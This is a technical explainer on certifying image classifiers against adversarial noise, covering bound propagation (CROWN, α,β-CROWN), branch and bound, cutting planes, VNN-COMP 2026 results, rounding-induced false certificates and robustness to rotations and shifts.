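The area depends linearly on α, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1. DeepPoly also minimizes the area, but when u = |l|, every slope gives the same area, and DeepPoly chooses α = 0 while CROWN chooses α = 1. Both worked examples contain such ties. In the two-pixel network, where l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, CROWN's choice gives a margin of 0.375 and DeepPoly's gives 0.125. In the network with inputs p and q, DeepPoly's choice is better. With α = 1, the lower bound on g + h drops from 0 to 2p, which can be −2, so the bound on the margin falls from 1 to −1 and the proof fails. The area is a reasonable guide for choosing α, but it doesn't reflect how the rest of the network uses the unit.

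Fast-Lin is the special case that uses Wong and Kolter's slope, α = u/(u − l), at every unstable ReLU. The two lines bounding each of these ReLUs are then parallel, so the linear functions that bound an output from below and above differ only in their constants. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced Fast-Lin in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, together with Fast-Lip, which bounds how quickly the output can change within the ball. They found both methods at least 100 times faster than those based on linear programming, with bounds of similar quality.

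### What CROWN certified

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on fully connected networks, using 100 random test images and one processor core. For each image they picked a random rival class and computed the radius within which the network cannot switch to that class. The table shows average radii for two networks with 1,024 units per layer, a four-layer network for MNIST and a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10. The attack column gives the average size of the smallest successful change that attacks found.

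| Data | Norm | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Attack | Time, Fast-Lin | Time, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ1 | 0.728 | 1.576 | 1.882 | 17.2 | 1.8 s | 3.5 s |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 0.065 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 1.89 | 1.8 s | 3.8 s |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 0.130 | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 0.092 | 0.865 | 1.091 | 22.2 | 13.2 s | 22.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.0041 | 0.0594 | 0.0750 | 0.973 | 12.6 s | 21.8 s |
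| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 0.0218 | 9.0 s | 16.7 s |

CROWN's radii are 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's, but they take roughly twice as long to compute. The advantage grows with depth, from about 9% with two layers to as much as 28% with six. On networks small enough for Reluplex, both Reluplex and a method that solves a linear program for every unit were orders of magnitude slower than CROWN.

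The distances in the attack column are 8 to 20 times those in the CROWN column, and the true distance to the nearest adversarial example lies somewhere between the two. In the ℓ∞ norm, the factor is about 4 for a two-layer MNIST network and 13 for the four-layer one, so much of the gap probably comes from errors that build up over the layers. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the certified CIFAR-10 radius of 0.00169 is less than half of one brightness step (1/255). The random choice of rival class makes the certified radii larger. Against the class with the second-highest probability, the MNIST radius in the ℓ∞ norm falls from 0.0100 to 0.0086.

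Networks with smooth activation functions took about 20% longer. On CIFAR-10 networks with six layers of 2,048 units, the ℓ∞ radius was 0.00114 with ReLUs and 0.00055 with tanh or arctan. The networks were trained separately, so the difference may come from the networks themselves or from the quality of the bounds.

### Optimised slopes

A program can improve the bound by adjusting the slopes with gradient steps instead of setting them by a rule, because the bound is a differentiable function of the slopes. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced this idea, now known as α-CROWN. In the two-pixel network, the bound rises by 0.5 per unit of α as long as α is below 0.5. With a step size of 0.4, three steps from DeepPoly's choice of 0 take α to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, and the bound rises from 0.125 to 0.225, 0.325 and 0.375. The search can stop at any time and still give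 a valid bound.

With fixed ranges for the hidden units, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with the triangle relaxation. α-CROWN can do better than that program because it also tightens the ranges [l, u]. These ranges come from backward substitution too, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers, and the gradient steps improve them along with the final bound. In the network with inputs p and q, lowering the slopes for g and h from 1 to 0 raises the lower bound on g + h from −2 to 0, which turns an unstable ReLU into an active one. A linear programming solver must keep l and u fixed, since treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

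Each hidden unit could have its own set of slopes for computing its range, but the number of slopes would then grow with the square of the layer width. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lets the units of a layer share one set, which loses some precision but keeps the optimisation manageable.

### Case splits inside the bound

Even perfect slopes leave an error at each unstable ReLU. Splitting the ReLU into an active and an inactive case, as Reluplex does, removes that error. Branch and bound computes a bound for each case, discards any case with a positive bound, and splits the others again. Computing these bounds by backward substitution is much faster than solving a linear program for each case, but it has a flaw when used naively, which the two-pixel network illustrates.

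In the inactive case, a ≤ 0 and the margin is b = x1 − x0 + 0.125. Backward substitution minimises this over the whole box and gets 0.125, at x0 = x1 = 0.25. But a is 0.5 at that corner, so the corner is outside the inactive case. The program replaced the ReLU with 0, which is justified only when a ≤ 0, but did not enforce that constraint in the minimisation.

Xu and colleagues proved that this flaw makes the search incomplete. Two splits can contradict each other, so that no image satisfies both. Backward substitution may still return a negative bound for this empty case, even after every ReLU has been split. Their program therefore called a linear programming solver when the search got stuck or too many cases had accumulated.

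β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, puts the condition into the bound instead. For a case with t ≤ 0 it adds βt to the bound, and for a case with t ≥ 0 it subtracts βt, where β is any number that is not negative. In both cases the extra term is zero or negative for every image that meets the condition, so the bound remains valid. The inactive case above becomes

b + βa = (2β − 1)x0 + (1 − β)x1 + 0.25β + 0.125,

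the same expression as before with β in place of α. Its minimum over the box reaches 0.375 for any β from 0.5 to 1. Larger values make it worse again, because the coefficient of x1 turns negative. The active case already gives 0.375 without any correction.

The multiplier β also identifies cases that no input can satisfy. Suppose a case requires b ≤ 0, but b is at least 0.125 throughout the box. The added term βb is then at least 0.125β, so the bound grows without limit as β increases. More generally, the optimal α and β give the same result as a linear program that includes all the split conditions. Once every unstable ReLU has been split, that program describes the network exactly, so β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete.

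The method also runs well on graphics processors, where it can bound hundreds or thousands of cases in parallel. Linear programming solvers are hard to run this way.

The order of the splits matters too. A widely used rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the bound and splits the ReLU with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching uses such estimates to pick a few candidates, computes the bounds after each split, and chooses the split that gives the best bounds.

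### Cutting planes

Some claims still need too many splits. The triangle relaxation treats every ReLU separately, so it allows combinations of ReLU outputs that the network can never produce. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes some of these combinations without removing any that the network can produce. For example, there may be two ReLUs that no image in the ball makes active at once. The mixed-integer encoding gives each ReLU a switch that is 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, so the switches for these two always satisfy d1 + d2 ≤ 1. If the solver allows fractional values, the relaxation may let both switches be 0.8, which the cut rules out.

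*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends β-CROWN to accept any such inequality, including those that link units from distant layers. Each cut gets its own multiplier, much like a split condition. The method, GCP-CROWN, gets the cuts from a commercial mixed-integer solver with branching turned off. The solver runs on the CPU while the GPU continues splitting, and the search uses each new cut as it arrives. Because the best cuts arrive late, the program works on the easiest cases first.

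The next table shows this development on three CIFAR-10 networks. There are 100 claims for each network, each about one image, one radius and one rival class. Times are averages in seconds, and the brackets give the share of claims that timed out after an hour.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep | Average branches, Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs (BaBSR) | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) | 1,021 |
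| Optimised slopes | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) | 119,523 |
| β-CROWN | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) | 208,018 |
| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 (0%) | 3.0 (0%) | 3.9 (0%) | 2,581 |

Up to β-CROWN, the gains came with more branches, because each branch took so little time. Cuts then reduced the number of branches about eighty-fold on the Base network. The averages exaggerate the difference for typical claims, since every timeout counts as 3,600 seconds. On the Base network, three timeouts account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average. Better branching also contributed to β-CROWN's result, since it averaged 226 seconds with the older BaBSR rule.

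Mixed-integer solvers are slow on large networks and may not find a single cut before time runs out. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduces BICCOS, a method that derives cuts from the search instead. If the program has verified that there is no counterexample with units 1 and 3 both inactive, the rest of the search can exclude that case with the cut d1 + d3 ≥ 1.

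By itself, this cut doesn't help in the same search tree. If the tree first split on unit 1, the other half has d1 = 1, which already satisfies the inequality. BICCOS therefore drops some of the conditions and tries to verify the case again. If the proof still works with unit 3 inactive and no condition on unit 1, the cut becomes d3 = 1, which also helps in the other half. Before the main search, BICCOS also grows several small trees with different splits, because a cut from one tree is valid in all of them.

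On networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, the gains were modest. In a CIFAR-100 benchmark, BICCOS verified 125 claims and β-CROWN verified 119, out of at most 168 that could have been true. The differences were larger on some smaller networks trained mostly on adversarial examples rather than on certified bounds. Wang and colleagues measured plain CROWN on these networks, and Zhou and colleagues measured the three later methods. The table's figures are percentages of 200 test images, and its last column gives the share that withstood an attack.

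| Network | ε | CROWN | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 0.3 | 1.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 2/255 | 23.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 21.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |

An image can be robust even when a proof fails. In the MNIST row, plain CROWN could certify almost none of the images, yet at least three quarters were robust. A semidefinite relaxation, which is tighter than the triangle but much slower to solve, had certified 43.4%. It needed more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN took seconds on average.

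### How α,β-CROWN combines the parts

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which has won several of the yearly competitions, contains all of these methods. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe its usual sequence of steps:

1. Projected gradient descent looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the claim is false and the program stops.
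2. One round of bound propagation without splits tries to prove the claim. If it fails, the program keeps the ranges of the hidden units for the next step.
3. Branch and bound splits the problem and bounds many cases in parallel, while further attacks look for counterexamples inside them. The program stops when it has verified every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

For image classifiers, the program usually splits on ReLUs. Splitting the range of each pixel would take too long, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. For networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft controllers, splitting the inputs works better. The program then picks the input whose coefficient in the final linear bound, multiplied by the width of the input's range, is largest in absolute value.

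Backward substitution needs only a pair of linear bounds for each operation, so α,β-CROWN also accepts multiplication, division, sines and softmax. This lets users verify formulas that contain a network, for instance to prove that a neural controller keeps a robot stable.

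## How much noise, and how large a network, can be certified now?

In 2026, the best verifiers can prove or disprove most of the robustness claims researchers test them on, for image networks with a few million parameters. How much noise they can certify depends mostly on how the network was trained. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy is about 66% when each pixel may change by up to two of the 255 brightness steps, and about 40% at eight steps.

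### The 2026 competition

The best evidence on network size comes from VNN-COMP, the yearly competition that α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. Ladner and colleagues, who report the results, define an instance as a network, a claim about it and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, whose time limits should total no more than six hours. Each team chooses one of three equally priced cloud machines, and the top four teams all chose the one with an A10G graphics processor.

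A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. Speed does not matter within the time limit. If two verifiers give different answers, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. They then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

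| Place | Verifier | Score | Solved, of 3,373 | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

NeuralSAT solved 89% of a large sentence-classification benchmark but scored zero on it because of 86 penalties. It would have placed third overall without them. Vibecheck, a newcomer, finished within 3% of the winner. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. It combines zonotopes, optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound.

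The next table gives results for four image benchmarks. Residual networks (ResNets) are convolutional networks with shortcuts that skip some layers. VGG16 is a large convolutional network for ImageNet photographs. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Claims | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted by α,β-CROWN | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck |
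|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two ResNets | 2.5 and 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| TinyImageNet, one ResNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, two vision transformers | 68,000 and 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% | 55.5% |

The time limit was 100 seconds per claim, except for VGG16, where it averaged 20 minutes. The benchmark organisers selected the images, so these percentages are not certified accuracies. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that plain CROWN could certify and kept a small share with known adversarial examples, to catch unsound verifiers. For the transformers, they removed the easy images and those on which an attack succeeded.

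Because of this selection, few of the transformer claims are likely to be false, so the benchmark would hardly expose a verifier that certifies false claims, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, but it also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its perfect score therefore needs independent confirmation.

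For some networks, no verifier has proved any of the claims tested. One benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers in which most weights are either 1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of its 45 claims, but no verifier proved any of the other nine.

### How large are these networks?

The residual networks in the competition are somewhat smaller than those in ordinary use. The larger CIFAR-100 network has nearly the same structure as ResNet-18, a common small model, but only about a third of its roughly 11 million parameters. The gap is much wider for transformers. The benchmark's transformers have only two or three layers and less than a thousandth of the roughly 86 million parameters in ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer. They classify about 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. The claims allow each pixel to change by just one brightness step.

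The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to certify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about VGG16, a full-sized model from 2014, but fewer than two thirds of those about transformers roughly 1,800 times smaller. The VGG16 claims range from changes to a single pixel to changes across all 150,528 input values, and a claim about a few pixels leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable. Transformers are also harder because they multiply computed quantities together and apply softmax, and both operations need their own relaxations.

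Certificates based on a Lipschitz constant scale to larger networks. The constant, L, limits how quickly the margin can change as the input moves. If the margin at an image is larger than L·ε, it stays positive throughout the ball of radius ε. The program computes L once for the whole network, and each image then needs only a quick comparison. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that recent work has applied such certificates to models with billions of parameters. But L describes the network's most sensitive behaviour anywhere, so it can greatly exaggerate the sensitivity near a particular image. Networks usually need special training or a special architecture to keep L small.

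### Certified accuracy at the usual radii

The table below shows the highest certified accuracies in the 2026 comparisons by Melis and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues, at the radii that most publications use. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it includes both the best ReLU network and the best network overall.

| Data | ε (ℓ∞) | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
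| MNIST | 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, wide network | 41.89% | 28.35% |

MNIST is nearly solved even at a radius of 0.3, which is about 76 brightness steps. Its digits are almost pure black and white, so a network can ignore large changes in brightness without losing much information. Colour photographs are much harder. The best networks for certification at a radius of 8/255 misclassify nearly half of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while ordinary training reaches well over 95% accuracy.

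SortNet, from 2022, still holds the record at 8/255. Its architecture prevents any score from changing by more than the largest change to any pixel, so a margin above 2ε is enough for a certificate. De Palma calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" in this setting, but they do not have the same advantage at smaller radii. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94%, about nine points below the MTL-IBP network's.

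For ReLU networks, progress at the larger radius, 8/255, has almost stopped. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, plain interval training, the oldest of the interval-based methods, reaches 35.28% at this radius, only half a point below AD-CERT. At 2/255 it reaches 55.99%, ten points below the best result. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers concentrate on large radii.

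The bottleneck also differs between the two radii. Ladner and colleagues report how many of the 10,000 test images α,β-CROWN could neither certify nor refute within 1,000 seconds. Adding these to the certified images gives an upper limit on the share that could be robust:

| CIFAR-10 network | ε | Certified | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
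| Wide | 2/255 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the other network but could be more robust, so a better verifier might reverse their ranking. At 8/255, a perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by little more than a percentage point, so any large gain has to come from better networks.

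Networks trained to be certified give up some accuracy compared with adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained network that served as AD-CERT's teacher at 8/255 classified 73.55% of images correctly without perturbation and 41.99% correctly under AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The AD-CERT network is 20 points less accurate on unperturbed images and about five points less accurate under attack, but nearly all the images it classifies correctly under attack are certified.

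Verification on this scale takes a lot of computing time. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the selected MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours for the SABR networks. Lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut these totals to 208 and 227 hours without changing which networks offered the best trade-offs. They argue that training should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of relying on longer and longer searches to certify a few more images.

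### The ceiling on separate relaxations

Most fast verifiers relax each unstable ReLU separately. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, so no such method can do better than a linear program with the tightest possible triangles. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Their framework covers the methods of Wong and Kolter, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN, and the same limit applies to α-CROWN when it does not split.

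The fast methods might still have been far below that ceiling, in which case better algorithms for the same relaxation could close much of the gap between certificates and attacks. To find out, Salman and colleagues computed the ceiling by solving linear programs for the ranges of the hidden units as well as for the final margin. The experiments covered normally and robustly trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took more than 22 years of processor time. The best bounds possible under the relaxation were not much closer to the attack results than those of the fast methods. Most of the gap therefore came from the relaxation or from weaknesses in the attacks, not from shortcuts in computing the relaxation.

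The network from the previous section, with inputs p and q between −1 and 1, g = ReLU(p + q) and h = ReLU(p − q), shows how this happens. The upper lines gave a limit of 3 for g + h, although the true maximum is 2. At p = 1 and q = 0, both ReLUs receive 1, but the top edge of each triangle allows an output of 1.5. Nothing can tighten the triangles, because both ReLU inputs reach −2 and 2. A verifier that relaxes the two ReLUs separately can't prove that g + h stays below 2.5, although it does.

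One solution is to relax several ReLUs together. In the example, every point in the box satisfies

g + h ≤ p + 1.

The two sides are equal at all four corners, and since ReLUs only bend upwards, g + h cannot rise above the right-hand side in between. The inequality therefore gives the exact maximum of 2. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) introduced a method that computes such joint constraints for small groups of ReLUs in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. Computation rises quickly with group size, so the choice of groups matters. The cutting planes of GCP-CROWN and BICCOS also link several ReLUs, so they can go beyond the ceiling too.

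The other solution is branching, which gives the exact answer here with three cases. If p + q ≤ 0, then g is 0 and the triangle for h gives a maximum of 2. If p + q ≥ 0, then g is p + q, but the triangle for h still allows a total of 3 at p = q = 1, so this half is split again on the sign of p − q. The total is then either 2p or p + q, and neither exceeds 2.

The competition gives some idea of how much branching contributes. SuperSimple uses an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It solved 46% of all instances in the regular track, so many claims don't need branching. But it proved none of the claims about the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 for CIFAR-100 and 139 for TinyImageNet. This comparison exaggerates the effect of branching, because these benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN can certify, and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

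Branching removes the ceiling in principle, but each split can double the number of cases, so researchers are looking for ways to bound fewer of them. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how the lower bound changes as α,β-CROWN adds splits. On five networks, at least 96.6% of individual splits raised the bound or left it unchanged. Their program, BMiner, therefore adds several splits at once. If these prove the case, it works back to find how few would have been enough. On 500 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, this reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

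For networks with too many unstable units, some programs give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode that runs the network on sampled inputs and gives a guarantee with a stated probability. The mode can handle large networks because it needs no information about their internal structure.

### Certificates and rounding

Rounding in a deployed network can make a certificate false. Murray demonstrated this with an existing Lipschitz-based certifier, even though that certifier computes with exact fractions and has been formally verified.

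Murray searched near the class boundaries of three naturally trained networks and easily found false certificates, but only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the usual radii, an attack on the certified test images found none. Rounding errors in these networks are tiny compared with most margins.

An opponent who controls the weights can change that. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network, then adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In real arithmetic the change has almost no effect. In single precision, however, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so 0.02 + 1,000,000 − 1,000,000 comes out as 0, and small differences between the scores are lost.

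The altered network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the running network assigned to a different class. The same manipulation produced 204 false certificates for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, about 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. These counts are minimums because the search could have missed some.

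The networks with hidden behaviour that Szász and colleagues built are more extreme, classifying 98.11% of MNIST images correctly in one computing environment and 0.11% in another. One network's accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% when the graphics processor handled one image at a time instead of ten. All ten verifier set-ups tested detected this problem. But none detected a network that changes its behaviour between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and none was sound for every order of additions. DeepZ and DeepPoly also failed these two tests, even though both make allowances for rounding. Szász and colleagues proved that such allowances do not cover every order in which a computer might add the same numbers.

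Murray adds a second term to the Lipschitz check, so that the margin must exceed L·ε by enough to cover the rounding error. The program bounds that error for every input in the ball, not only for the original image. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray's searches had refuted, took milliseconds per image, and lost few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where using measurements from a high-precision run of the network recovered most of the loss. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program is unverified Python and covers only ℓ2 balls and fully connected networks. Branch-and-bound verifiers for convolutional networks would need a comparable safeguard against rounding error, and Szász and colleagues expect that any practical solution will have to assume a great deal about the hardware and software.

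The competition has addressed a related problem with counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that lay slightly outside the permitted input set, so the rules could accept both one verifier's proof of a claim and another's counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the claim's conditions exactly and ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the network's output fell short of violating the claim by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier still received its points, but its answer could not count against another verifier's proof. These rules make the scoring reproducible but do not make a proof valid on other hardware.

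Rounding the stored weights also makes the deployed network differ from the one in the proof. Tumlin and colleagues treat the unknown rounding errors in the weights as a set and pass it through the network, much as other verifiers do with a set of images. With errors of the size that 8-bit storage causes in one layer of an MNIST network, their method certified the classification of 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. It does not yet model rounding during the calculation itself.

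### One image and one radius

Because certificates are local, a certified accuracy of 66.04% on CIFAR-10 means 6,604 separate proofs, each about one test image. They prove nothing about a new photograph, even one that looks very similar to a test image, unless it lies inside one of the certified balls.

The percentage is still useful as a statistical estimate. If new images come from the same source as the test images, and nobody used the test images to design or tune the network, close to 66% of the new images should get a certificate. With 10,000 test images, random variation alone gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The share could be much lower for pictures taken with a different camera or in different weather.

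An attacker may also be able to choose which image to alter, and will then look for one without a certificate. About a third of the CIFAR-10 test images have none even at 2/255, so the average certified accuracy over the test set offers little assurance against such an attacker.

A guarantee for a new image requires another run of the verifier. Branch and bound may need many minutes per image, which is too slow for most uses, but Lipschitz-based certifiers are fast enough. Murray ran one on all 500,000 test cases of HIGGS, a large particle physics dataset. Such a certifier uses one constant for the whole network, but its certificates are still local because it compares that constant with the margin at each input. The margin approaches zero near the boundary between two classes, so no certificate is possible there, however good the network is.

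A certificate also holds only up to its stated radius. One for ε = 2/255 covers changes of up to two brightness steps per pixel, so if even one pixel changes by three steps, the proof no longer applies. The network will usually still classify that image correctly, but this has to be proved separately with a larger input set.

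## Why does a noise certificate not cover a shifted or rotated image?

If a camera moves slightly between two photographs, a person sees the same scene in both, but many pixel values can differ by far more than two or three brightness steps. A noise certificate for one photograph covers the other only if all these differences stay within the certified ball, and the differences near a sharp edge are usually too large.

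### Moving the content of an image

A spatial transformation moves image content to new positions. A few numbers are enough to describe the common ones. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate an image by an angle θ around its centre and then shift it by δu pixels horizontally and δv vertically. Content at the point (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

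u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu
v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv.

Scaling and shearing take only a few more numbers to describe. A vector field deformation is more general because it gives each pixel its own displacement. Ruoss and colleagues point out that rotations and shifts are special cases of it.

In practice, programs compute the new image backwards. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure step by step. For each pixel of the new image, the program undoes the transformation to find the point in the old image that its content came from. This point usually lies between pixels, so the program needs a rule for reading a value there.

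The standard rule is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. Write p(i, j) for the value of the old image at column i and row j, and suppose the point lies a fraction f of the way to the next column and a fraction g of the way to the next row. Its value is

(1 − f)(1 − g)·p(i, j) + f(1 − g)·p(i+1, j) + (1 − f)g·p(i, j+1) + fg·p(i+1, j+1).

For example, let the four pixels be 0, 1, 0.4 and 0.8, in the order of the formula, with f = 0.25 and g = 0.5. The weights are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125, and the result is 0.125 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.375.

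Checking shifts requires a verifier because interpolation allows fractional shifts, which give infinitely many images. If shifts could only be whole numbers of pixels, shifts of up to three pixels in each direction would give 7 × 7 = 49 images, and one could run the network on all of them.

### Rotations and shifts as attacks

Engstrom and colleagues tested how often small rotations and shifts fool a classifier. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tried 775 combinations per image (31 angles and five shifts along each axis) and counted an image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. They compared ordinary networks with networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ noise.

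| Data | Training | Unaltered images | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.31% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| MNIST | Against ℓ∞ noise | 98.65% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against ℓ∞ noise | 80.21% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |

Training against noise gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST it made the network much more vulnerable to shifts, and on CIFAR-10 it improved accuracy against combined rotations and shifts by only about three percentage points. These networks had no certificates, but a certificate would not have changed the result, since it covers only images inside its ball. When Engstrom and colleagues combined noise with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

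Even a single random rotation and shift, not chosen by an attacker, lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.62% to 60.93%. Part of the loss could have come from content that moved out of the frame, so a second test used images with a wide black border, which kept all the content in view. The full search still reduced accuracy to 6.55%.

Gradient-based search is good at finding pixel noise that fools a network, but it did badly at finding rotations and shifts that do. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy to 62.69%, while picking the worst of ten random transformations lowered it to 20.13%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's error against the angle and the shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. An image could also be classified correctly at one angle, misclassified at a slightly larger one, and classified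 correctly again beyond that.

Better training helps a good deal. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, then classified each test image by a vote over the predictions for several randomly transformed copies. Under the full search, accuracy rose from 26% to 98% on MNIST, from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet. Like any accuracy under attack, these figures are upper limits on the true worst-case accuracy. The search tests angles 2° apart, and given the scattered pattern of errors, a network could well fail between them.

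Later work found whole ranges of transformations that cause misclassification. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) used verification to prove that a network misclassifies every image in a set, rather than that it classifies them all correctly. One such set, for a CIFAR-10 network, contained about 10⁵⁹⁹ geometrically transformed images.

### How far away is a shifted image?

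Suppose a 28 × 28 image is black (0) in its left half and white (1) in its right half. Its content shifts left by t pixels, where t is at most 1, and more white enters from the right. Each pixel in the last black column takes a fraction t of its value from the white pixel beside it, so it changes from 0 to t. Every other pixel keeps its value, because its neighbour on the right has the same colour.

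A shift of t pixels therefore changes 28 pixel values by t. The shifted image is at distance t from the original in the ℓ∞ norm, t·√28 or about 5.3t in the ℓ2 norm, and 28t in the ℓ1 norm. An ℓ∞ certificate for ε = 0.1 covers a shift of 0.1 pixels. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, 8/255 covers about 0.03 pixels and 2/255 covers less than 0.01. The other norms do not help much. The average radii that CROWN certified on its four-layer MNIST network would cover shifts of 0.01 pixels in the ℓ∞ norm, 0.04 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.07 in the ℓ1 norm.

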